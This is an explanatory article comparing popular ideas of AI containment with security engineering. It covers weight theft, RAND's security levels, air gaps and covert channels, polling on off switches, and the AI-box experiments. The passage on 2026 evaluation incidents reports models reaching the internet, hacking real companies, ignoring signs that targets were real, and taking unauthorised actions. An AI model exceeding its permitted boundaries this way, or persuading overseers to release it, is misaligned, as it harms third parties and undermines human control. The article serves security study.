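# Air gaps, Faraday cages and kill switches: popular ideas of AI containment compared with security engineering

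## What is being protected, and from whom?

AI containment means keeping an artificial intelligence system, and the files that make it up, under the control of the organisation responsible for it. Popular accounts tend to picture physical measures, such as a computer with no internet connection, a metal room that blocks radio waves, or a switch that turns the machine off. Security engineers use versions of all three, but they begin by listing what an attacker would want and who the attacker might be. The top target is the model's weights, which are stored as a file of numbers.

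### The weights

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts its training data well. They hold what the model has learned and can be copied like any other file. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the US policy research organisation RAND (2024), explains that weights are an attractive target because they are the end product of everything expensive in AI development. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not including data and research.

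Whoever copies the file avoids those costs. RAND named only two things a thief would still need. The first is computing power for inference (running the finished model), which in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The second is the architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which a thief might infer from the weights. Sella Nevo, who led the study, was slightly more cautious in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said the weights do not always reveal the full architecture and the thief also needs some skill in machine learning, but he called these "fairly small potatoes" beside the work of producing the weights. The price per token also assumes hardware with enough memory to hold the model, which an ordinary laptop lacks but a company, a state or a criminal group could get by renting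 servers.

The thief also escapes the owner's restrictions. A company that keeps its weights private usually sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send requests to the company's own servers. The company can monitor the requests, block some of them and close accounts. It also trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The company can't monitor a copy running on somebody else's hardware, and fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, can remove the refusals. Nevo made both points, as did Thiergart, co-lead of a cross-industry group that works on the highest level of protection for weights, in the talk *Security* (2025).

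Some developers deliberately let others run and modify their models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3, so users can now download, modify, fine-tune and run it on their own machines, according to Lv (2026), *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. A thief who takes a closed model can do the same without the owner's consent. RAND noted that once a model is public, guarding any particular copy has no further value.

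Nobody can reverse such a theft. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft, while the thief can make further copies at almost no cost. The company cannot disable a stolen copy the way it would cancel a stolen password, or prove that every copy has been deleted. Leading models have already leaked. RAND counted one certain leak and one debatable one by 2024, and cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

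The loss from a theft shrinks in one respect as newer models overtake the stolen one. Nevo accepted this for economic competition between countries, though he thought a theft could still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. He did not accept it for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer releases a better one.

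AI companies hold secrets other than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study, examines the techniques and design knowledge used to build models. According to the study, a stolen weight file gives its new holder a working model at once, while a stolen technique can improve every model the holder trains afterwards. A technique may also fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation, so barriers that would hold back a very large file do little to stop it from leaking. Conclusions about protecting weights therefore do not carry over to research secrets.

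### Three aims under one word

"Containment" covers three separate aims. The first is theft prevention, which means stopping people, whether spies, criminals or employees, from taking the weights. The second is confinement, which means stopping an AI from copying itself out or acting outside the environment its operators have allowed. The third is shutdown, the ability to stop a system that is already running.

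A measure can serve one of these and do nothing for another. Cutting the power stops a running model, but a thief can still take the file on the disk, and a copy in another building is unaffected. Background checks on staff make theft less likely but do not affect what the model does. Encrypting the stored weights protects them if somebody steals the disk, but they have to be decrypted for the model to run, so encrypted storage does not limit what the model does.

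Preventing theft and confining an AI overlap most when the AI would have to move its own weights. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a system in a given time, slows both a human thief and a model copying itself. But an AI agent allowed to send email or issue commands to other computers can cause damage with a few hundred characters, far below any cap that would leave the service usable.

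Thiergart distinguished theft from loss of control, and argued that data centres should treat AI systems as a new type of insider threat. She said that no system specification could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, and that strong containment could only provide time to find better solutions. She offered this as a judgement without proof, and it applies only to confining an AI, not to preventing ordinary theft by people.

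RAND's study deals only with theft, copying and imitation of the weights. Its security levels therefore describe how hard a model is to steal. A company could reach a high level and still have no quick way to halt a model that misbehaves.

### The basic terms

Exfiltration means moving data out of a system without permission. The best-known defence against it is the *air gap*, the absence of any network connection between a computer or network and the outside world. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) notes that data can still cross an air gap if a person moves it by hand, for example by carrying a disk across a room from one computer to another. Popular accounts often omit this detail.

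Two further terms describe leaks that need no ordinary connection. A *covert channel* is a hidden path by which software already inside a machine deliberately sends data out, for instance by sound, light or radio emission. The *covert channel* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies two cooperating parties, a sender and a receiver. A *side channel* is information that a working system gives away unintentionally, without a cooperating sender. NIST's *side channel* entry mentions running time, memory use, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions. For example, changes in a processor's power consumption can reveal the key it is using to decrypt a message. Keeping hostile software off a machine prevents a covert channel, but a side channel can exist on a machine that nobody has tampered with.

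A *Faraday cage* is a conductive enclosure that blocks radio waves. It may be as small as a box or as large as a room.

An *insider threat* is the risk from people or software agents that have legitimate access. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, includes insiders who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so a careless engineer counts as well as a bribed one. Shirey's definition of an inside attack refers to an "entity" that uses its authorised access in unapproved ways, and an AI agent with a company account could be such an entity.

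A *kill switch* is any means of shutting an AI system down quickly, from revoking its access to cutting its power. The term covers procedures as well as physical switches.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, and eight of those worked in information security. The others were six security specialists from government, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats.

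RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help someone steal the weights, from the interviews and the published literature. A vector made the list if the researchers found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that had never become public. RAND sorted the vectors into nine categories, which include software flaws, stolen credentials, compromised suppliers, physical break-ins and the recruitment of employees. One category contains only eavesdropping, side-channel attacks and access to air-gapped networks. RAND stressed that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a company with a perfectly shielded room would still have to worry about a bribed employee inside it.

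RAND then defined five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and matched each with a security level. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely each class was to succeed with each attack vector against an average technology company. RAND generally assigned a countermeasure to the lowest level at which the matching attacker scored above 1, then adjusted the levels in further rounds of consultation.

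| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
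| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people with varied skills, one year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders are in the same row as crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures needed only partly overlap. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers in its row, but one at SL5, the top level, only "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated informally that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

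The ratings behind the scale are pooled from expert opinions, which diverged most about the strongest attackers. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. On SL4 and SL5, some held that the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Side-channel attacks were among the vectors that divided them most. The ratings may also be too low, because several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

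The levels are therefore more reliable for naming kinds of opponent than for predicting whether a given defence will hold. RAND presented its lists of measures as guidance for security teams and said they were not a complete standard. The names are still in use. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the attacker classes and the five levels and built their own scale on them.

### How long a terabyte takes to move

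RAND's analysis assumes that frontier models have two properties. They must be available online almost constantly, which makes them hard to isolate, and they are very large, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or prevent. A simple formula shows how much protection the size gives:

transfer time = size in bits ÷ rate in bits per second

If each parameter (a single learned number) occupies one byte (eight bits), a model with one trillion parameters fills a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) collection lists models of this size, and the company's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Developers store parameters at different levels of precision, and the file size and transfer time change in proportion.

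At one gigabit per second, the speed of a good office connection, the one-terabyte file takes about two and a quarter hours to transfer. At one megabit per second it takes 93 days, at one kilobit per second about 250 years, and at one bit per second about 250,000 years. These figures assume a steady rate and no errors.

The result depends just as much on what the attacker wants to steal. The weights' size protects them because they would take so long to send, but the keys and passwords that guard them are short. A common type of encryption key is 256 bits long and would take a little over four minutes to send at one bit per second.

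## What do people expect to contain an AI?

Researchers have published very little on how people outside the field imagine an AI being kept under control. Pollsters often ask about AI, but mostly about jobs, regulation and whether people feel hopeful or worried. A June 2026 poll did ask about an off switch, but its headline figure is easy to misread.

### A wish for an off switch

In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely US voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 6% disagreed and the rest were unsure. Agreement was 88% among Democrats, 86% among independents and 83% among Republicans. It was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 74%.

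The institute, which polls Americans on AI policy, drew its sample from online panels that people choose to join. It weighted the answers to match the population on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 vote. The stated margin of error is 4.2 percentage points, which does not account for any differences between people who join panels and those who don't. In 2023 the institute paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results were close. A few points of error would change little with a majority this large.

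The wording matters more, because the institute asked people to agree or disagree with a statement that mentioned no mechanism and no drawbacks. One voter might have pictured a red button in a data centre, while another imagined a law letting the government close a company's servers. Few people have a reason to turn down a guarantee with no stated drawbacks. Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

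Most of the survey's other questions gave voters two policies, with the strongest objection to each, and asked them to pick one. Support for the stricter policy was usually lower in these questions. For example, 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review. The questions cover different subjects, so the format can't explain the whole gap. Two questions about data centres give a cleaner comparison. Given a choice between banning a local data centre and allowing it with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose the ban. The share was 38% when the alternative included safety rules. Support for an off switch might also fall if voters had to weigh it against a harm such as a hospital losing a system it relied on, but the institute did not test this.

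The 86% figure also doesn't show that people believe an off switch exists. Someone who agrees that powerful systems *should* have one may think that these systems already do, that companies could easily add one, or that nobody yet knows how to build one. In the same survey, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. That question has the same agree-or-disagree weakness, but the result fits poorly with the idea that most voters think AI could simply be switched off.

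People want an off switch for other technologies too. Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, reported on a Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 US adults, in which six in ten said they would consider a computer chip implant in their brain if they could turn it on and off.

### What pollsters have not asked

No one appears to have published a survey on whether the general public thinks it could unplug a dangerous AI, or contain one by cutting its network connection or shielding its room. There also seems to be no interview study of how lay people picture a contained AI.

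The surveys with better samples cover other subjects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel recruited by probability sampling, which avoids the main weakness of opt-in panels. In June and July 2026 the center asked 1,320 US adults about regulation, local data centres and the effects they expected AI to have on areas such as jobs, education and privacy. It found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The center didn't ask about shutdown or isolation, and support for more regulation doesn't show whether a person thinks an AI could simply be unplugged.

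Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* collected comments from readers who thought it was too late to halt AI's progress. These readers were self-selected, and they were discussing AI development as a whole. Someone who thinks the world can't stop building AI may still assume that any particular machine can be switched off.

Only one survey seems to have tested this belief directly, and its respondents were experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning how far they agreed with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". He took the statement from objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. About 35% agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics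 averaged 2.93 and people in industry 2.71, both slightly below neutral, while AI safety researchers averaged 1.29. Asked to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent answered "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly".

Field also found that only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people) agreed with the statement, compared with 41% of the others. He suggested that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting it. His data are equally consistent with people who already worry about losing control of AI being more likely to read about how to prevent that.

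The sample limits what anyone can conclude from these numbers. Roughly one in ten of the people Field emailed responded. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, or around ten people, and most of them came through the fellowship programme that funded the study. The statement also included the word "always", so a respondent who thinks shutdown would work nearly every time should disagree with it. Still, about a third of this technically trained group agreed even with that wording, so ignorance of computers can't fully explain the belief. It is unknown how common the belief is among everyone else.

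### The AI in a box

People have proposed keeping an AI in a box since at least 2002, though written sources can't show how many people hold the idea. In July of that year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a US writer on AI risk, published an early and influential mailing-list post, *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002). He began by asking whether a conversation sounded familiar. One person proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to its programmers, until the programmers are convinced that it is safe. The other replies that an AI much smarter than a human would talk the programmers into releasing it. The first person can't imagine being persuaded, since it is always possible to say no.

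In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky said he had heard the proposal many times before he decided to test it. He was recalling the people he had argued with, who were not representative of the public.

His test was a role-playing game over text chat. Yudkowsky played the AI, and another person played a gatekeeper with the power to let it out. He played against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, and agreed to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in. Each game had to last at least two hours. After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released does not count as a win. The gatekeeper may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, but must keep talking. Neither player may reveal anything except the result.

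According to the encyclopaedia article *AI-box experiment*, Yudkowsky won both games in 2002 and lost two of three later ones. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, reports on its reference page *AI Boxing (Containment)* that another player, Justin Corwin, also talked his way out in many games but not all.

These games are weak evidence about real systems. There were few of them, and nobody else can check what persuaded the gatekeepers because the conversations are secret. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and could not imagine being talked round. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The rules also let one gatekeeper alone decide whether to release the AI, whereas an organisation could require several people to agree. Yudkowsky suggested a committee of gatekeepers as a variant for others to try. But a real AI might have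 months instead of hours, and nothing would stop it from offering bribes or lying about the outside world.

The games also started from the premise that the hardware was secure. Yudkowsky objected that even a perfectly sealed box would have a person at the end of its one channel, and "Humans are not secure". Security engineers call this an insider threat. His argument does not settle whether the box itself would leak.

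In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a narrower version of the idea, an Oracle AI that only answers questions. They considered various ways of controlling it and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The box is harder to build than it sounds because the AI is useless unless its answers leave the box, and people will act on those answers.

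Boxing also assumes that developers would want to keep the AI isolated. At a public debate in New York in March 2026, one speaker recalled people telling him that "no one would ever be dumb enough" to put such an AI on the internet. The transcript in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026) attributes this to Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, but the context suggests that the speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was arguing against Schmidt. The people he recalled were wrong about what developers would do, because companies now sell access to their most capable models over the internet.

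### Pulling the plug

The idea of cutting the power is older. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, mentioned it in a BBC radio talk in May 1951. He said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments", the human species should feel greatly humbled.

Barack Obama, then US president, joked about having somebody stay close to the power cord in a conversation with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. *WIRED* published the conversation in October 2016. Since Obama was joking, the remark is weak evidence of what he believed.

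Schmidt was serious when he said at the 2026 debate that there was plenty of evidence that a superintelligence "can be contained". He expected other AI systems to control it, rather than a plug, and said that people should stop and regulate the technology if it did not reflect human values.

Writers who warn about AI now treat the idea that people could just unplug it as an objection they have to answer. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) included it among its questions, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, said that the question "naturally arises". These writers expected readers to think of it, which is some evidence that the idea is common but doesn't show how common it is.

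### Why these ideas work for ordinary machines

The case for the off switch rests on the fact that a program runs only while its hardware has power. The person cutting the power doesn't have to understand what went wrong or persuade the machine to stop. Experience with earlier machines supports this. Helen Greiner, co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, described a focus group at the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*. Before the participants had seen a Roomba, they imagined something like the Terminator pushing a vacuum cleaner. Once they saw the small machine, she said, they knew they could give it a whack if it got "uppity". She thought people had stopped fearing desktop computers in the same way, after watching them crash.

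Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts much of this. It calls switching off "a practical and effective safeguard" for a model running on known infrastructure, where operators can disconnect it, revoke its permissions or shut down its hardware. The paper says this argument assumes that people notice the danger in time, that the dangerous activity is confined to components they can reach, and that stopping it does not create a greater hazard. A robot vacuum cleaner meets all these conditions. An AI that had copied itself elsewhere would fail the second, and one running a power grid might fail the third.

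People disagree about how often advanced AI would break the conditions that shutdown depends on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) considers shutdown a natural objection to claims of existential risk, and examines informal and mathematical arguments that it would not work. It finds that these arguments need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they can support such claims. So expecting shutdown to work is not an elementary mistake, and those who say it would fail have to explain which condition would break and why.

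Isolation has an equally good basis. A remote attacker needs a path into a computer, and a program on that computer needs a path to send data out. Removing the network connection closes the usual path in both directions, even if the software has flaws that nobody has discovered yet. The argument is stronger still for model weights, because such a large file would take a long time to leak through a hidden signal.

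The strongest version of the box combines isolation with human judgement. The AI can output only text, and a person reads it before anyone acts on it and can always refuse. This would be enough to contain ordinary software, but an AI might try to persuade that person.

Most laptops and phones can still connect by radio after their cables are unplugged. A Faraday cage addresses this by weakening radio waves, whatever message they carry and whoever sends them. The protection does not depend on the AI's behaviour or on anyone's resolve, and engineers can check it by measuring how much signal gets through the walls. Many people have seen the effect when a phone loses its signal in a metal lift.

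## How do isolated networks fail in practice?

An air gap blocks attackers who can reach a computer only over a network. To get past it, they need a person, a device or a piece of software to cross the gap, and few groups can arrange that. The security company ESET (2021) reviewed the publicly known malware built for isolated networks and traced all of it to advanced persistent threats. The industry uses this term for skilled, well-funded groups, often working for a state, that stay inside a target for months or years. An air gap should therefore stop most of the amateurs and criminals on RAND's scale, but not the insiders, who already work behind it.

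An isolated computer is never completely separate, because its operators have to bring in data, new software and security updates, and they usually want to take results out. Any delivery can bring in hostile code, whether on a USB drive, in an update or in equipment tampered with beforehand. Without updates, the machine keeps flaws that attackers already know about. In the decade before ESET's review, Microsoft patched more than ten critical Windows flaws of a kind useful to malware on USB drives, and an isolated machine gets such patches only if somebody carries them in. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, a researcher at ESET, said that air gaps do not stop attackers from "preying on outdated systems or poor employee habits".

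Isolation also makes attacks harder for defenders to detect. Security companies discover much new malware through reports their software sends automatically, and an isolated computer sends none. ESET called this "a significant blind spot" and found that several of the malware families had been active for many years before anyone exposed them. Operators can also believe a network is isolated when one mistaken setting has left a connection open.

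### Stuxnet and the 2008 breach

The best-known attack on an isolated network is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers identified in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control systems had no internet connection. According to most accounts, it crossed the air gap on a USB drive. Investigators and journalists have widely attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it. The worm carried its own instructions, so it could do its damage without contacting its makers. This kind of sabotage requires crossing the gap only once, to get the worm in, whereas stealing model weights also requires getting a very large file out.

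In 2008 a worm called Agent.btz got into US military networks. According to a second-hand account in conference slides from Ben-Gurion University, someone left an infected USB drive in the car park of a US base in the Middle East, and it ended up in a laptop attached to US Central Command's network. The worm then spread undetected to other classified and unclassified networks, and the Pentagon spent nearly a year removing it. Some experts attribute Agent.btz to Turla, an espionage group that Western governments link to Russia, but the security company ESET noted that others are not convinced.

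### Seventeen malware toolkits, all using USB drives

ESET's review shows that these two cases are typical. The company counted 17 malware toolkits for attacking air-gapped networks, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 were built to spy on Windows computers and used USB drives to move data across the gap. At least one could also carry out sabotage. About half could only carry data out, while the others could also bring in new commands.

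Most of the toolkits let the attacker work remotely. They infected an internet-connected computer in the target organisation and relied on employees, who were unaware of the attack, to carry drives between that computer and the isolated ones. In a few cases no connected computer was involved, which suggested to ESET that the attackers had someone on site.

ESET found no case, actual or suspected, in which the malware sent data across the gap by radio, sound or light. Researchers have demonstrated many such covert channels in laboratories, and ESET acknowledged claims that some had been used in real attacks, but nobody had published a peer-reviewed analysis of such an attack. ESET therefore advised organisations to block the methods that known malware uses before worrying about theoretical ones. The company sells software that detects malware on ordinary computers, so it has a commercial interest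 in this advice, but the advice also follows from its findings.

ESET counted only malware that passes information between an isolated system and an attacker, which leaves out an employee who copies files onto a drive. Three of the 17 toolkits are known only from leaked documents, and ESET never had samples to examine. The count may also miss attacks that used signals through the air, since these may leave less for investigators to find than an infected drive, and RAND's interviews suggested that most major state attacks stay secret. The record is therefore good evidence that USB drives are often sufficient, but weaker evidence that no state has ever used anything else.

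Reports since 2021 follow the same pattern. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes an espionage group that targeted isolated computers at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus from 2019. The tools travelled on USB drives that staff moved between machines. Between May 2022 and March 2024, the group repeatedly attacked a government organisation in an EU country with a second, more flexible toolset. ESET thought it quite unusual for one group to deploy two toolsets for air-gapped systems within five years, because breaching an isolated network takes far more resources than breaching a connected one.

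Two other reports are less conclusive about victims. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes tools that a North Korean group built to carry commands and stolen data on removable media, but it names no isolated network that the group breached. IBM's *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor* describes a USB worm that ran only on computers in Thailand. IBM inferred from this that Hive0154 might be trying to reach air-gapped government systems.

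No confirmed field case in any of these reports used a radio, sound or light channel.

The size of a model's weights file protects it well against theft through a slow hidden signal, but less well against theft by USB drive, because shops sell portable drives that hold more than a terabyte. Malware hiding on an employee's drive would struggle to conceal a file that filled it, but an insider who meant to take the weights would not have that problem. An air-gapped room therefore still needs rules about what people may carry in and out, and staff or equipment to enforce them.

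### AI tests that were not isolated

In 2026 four AI companies disclosed that their models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to keep them offline, and had then broken into other organisations' systems. The tests measure how well a model can hack, so the companies had turned off safeguards that normally block it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that this approach "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

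The first disclosure came on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test. OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated". The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through a program on OpenAI's own network, which fetched packages from the internet and kept copies. This was the only permitted path, and the models got out by exploiting flaws in the program that neither OpenAI nor the program's maker had known about.

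OpenAI's network had a single connection to the outside, so it was not air-gapped. Its safety depended on the software that guarded that connection. The connection existed because the computers inside needed software from outside, which is also why people carry USB drives into isolated buildings.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that an internal team had seen forbidden internet access in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant. They fixed the problems they knew about, rebuilt the package service and let the tests resume. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems and announced it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI later calculated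 that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It had been running similar monitoring on many training runs, but not on these tests.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in six of them. An outside testing company, Irregular, had provided the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and identified all three incidents the next day, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations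 that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a fourth case, from January. Anthropic said its first search had missed the set of transcripts that contained it, which came from tests with internet access. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

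The September assessment also revised Anthropic's explanation. In July the company had said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' behaviour, since the models appeared to believe that everything they reached was part of the exercise. The new assessment concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Anthropic still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

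The revision matters because it shows that relying on a model to notice a missing boundary and stop is not a substitute for isolation. One of Anthropic's models stopped when it concluded that its target was real. But when Anthropic re-ran the case from points in the transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs. Another model recognised a real company and continued anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

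Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. A Meta spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet" (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Fortune (2026) reported in early August that Meta was still investigating and had promised a full account. Google's cases dated from May but became public only in September, when the company confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini models broke into three companies' systems during a test by Irregular that was apparently set up incorrectly. Until then, Google had been one of the few leading AI companies without a disclosed lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

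The test isolation failures disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and Google all trace back to one supplier, Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that its other customers' disclosures concern the same underlying issue that Anthropic had reported in July, and that the issue originated in a single test scenario. Anthropic's account says instead that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Either way, these cases are better evidence of how far one supplier's mistake can spread than of how often companies make such mistakes.

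In the scenario Irregular described, the target company's invented name matched a real web domain. Irregular normally checks for such matches but missed this one. The match would have been harmless on a network with no outside connection, but the internet connection was open, and a few models targeted the real site.

Irregular also explained why nobody noticed the incidents sooner. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Hacking tests are designed to produce suspicious activity, so an alarm that looks for signs of an attack goes off constantly. Anthropic's first three incidents appeared in about one run in 23,500. At that rate, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had roughly a 4% chance of finding at least one.

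Testing the connection itself is much easier. A misconfigured machine can reach the internet even if no model ever tries, so an engineer can find the fault by trying to connect before the test starts. Anthropic listed validating every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. This would not have been enough at OpenAI, which said it had tested its environment beforehand, because the way out depended on flaws that nobody had yet discovered. OpenAI has since added controls meant to ensure that compromising one program is not enough to reach the internet.

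### What isolation costs

Companies keep some connections because full isolation would slow their work and cost money. OpenAI said in July that its new restrictions on infrastructure came "at the cost of research velocity". By late August it had paused some training of its latest models intended for release, and the largest such run it had planned was still on hold. It reported significant costs and delays, but isolation accounts for only some of them, because the company was also using the time to test its safeguards and study the models' behaviour.

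Isolation can also make a test less informative. Irregular argued that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test, because real attackers use the internet. A company that tests a model's hacking skill only in a sealed environment may underestimate what the model could do after release. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 live internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model took a series of unauthorised actions there, but no boundary failed because the testers had chosen not to have one.

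Training is easier to isolate than most other uses of a model. A developer can load the data in advance, and no customer is waiting for an answer. The main difficulty, which OpenAI ran into, is that modern training often has models write and run code that needs outside software. A developer can keep copies of that software inside the isolated network, but somebody has to select, inspect and update them.

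Employees can also use a model inside an isolated network by going to a terminal there. The model can still analyse documents or write code, but it can't search the web, send email or work with services outside the building, which are the abilities that make AI agents useful to many companies.

A public service cannot work this way, because requests have to come in over the internet and answers have to go out. The outgoing connection also has to carry a lot of data. A 750-word reply takes up about 4.5 kilobytes, so a service that sends a billion such replies a day sends out about 4.5 terabytes, several times the size of a one-terabyte weight file. A company selling access to its model therefore has to work out how to separate the weights from the computers that deal with customers, and how to control what passes between them. The draft SL5 standard does this by placing the weights in an isolated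 inner zone.

A developer could instead install the model on a customer's air-gapped network, as a government agency with secret documents might want. This protects the customer's data from remote attackers. But the weights are then in a building the developer does not control, and their safety depends on the customer's staff and its rules about USB drives.

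## How much data can escape from a computer with no network connection?

Even with no network connection, a computer gives off heat, light, sound and radio waves, which a covert channel can use to carry data. Much of the published research on these channels comes from Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, who have been demonstrating new ones since at least 2014. Guri (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, reviewed channels of seven kinds:

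- Electromagnetic channels use radio waves from parts such as memory chips and video cables.
- Magnetic channels use the magnetic field around a working processor or hard disk.
- Electrical channels use small disturbances on the power lines that feed the computer.
- Acoustic channels use sound, often too high for people to hear, from speakers, fans, disks or power supplies.
- Thermal channels use temperature changes that a neighbouring computer or a phone can sense.
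- Optical channels use status lights, screens or the infrared lamps on security cameras.
- Vibrational channels use tiny movements that reach a phone lying on the same table.

None of these channels gets an attacker into the machine. Malicious software must already be running there, and a receiver must be close enough to pick up the signal. In *COVID-bit*, Guri (2022) expected the receiver to be a phone or laptop carried by a dishonest employee or visitor, or a device hidden near the computer. Some channels require more. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) describes one that signals through a computer's control of USB power and works only if the malware has administrator rights. The channel in *LaserShark* (Kühnapfel, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) needs a clear view of a status light on an office device such as a desk telephone. The experiments in all these papers start after the break-in,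 so they measure only the last step of a theft.

### Measured rates and distances

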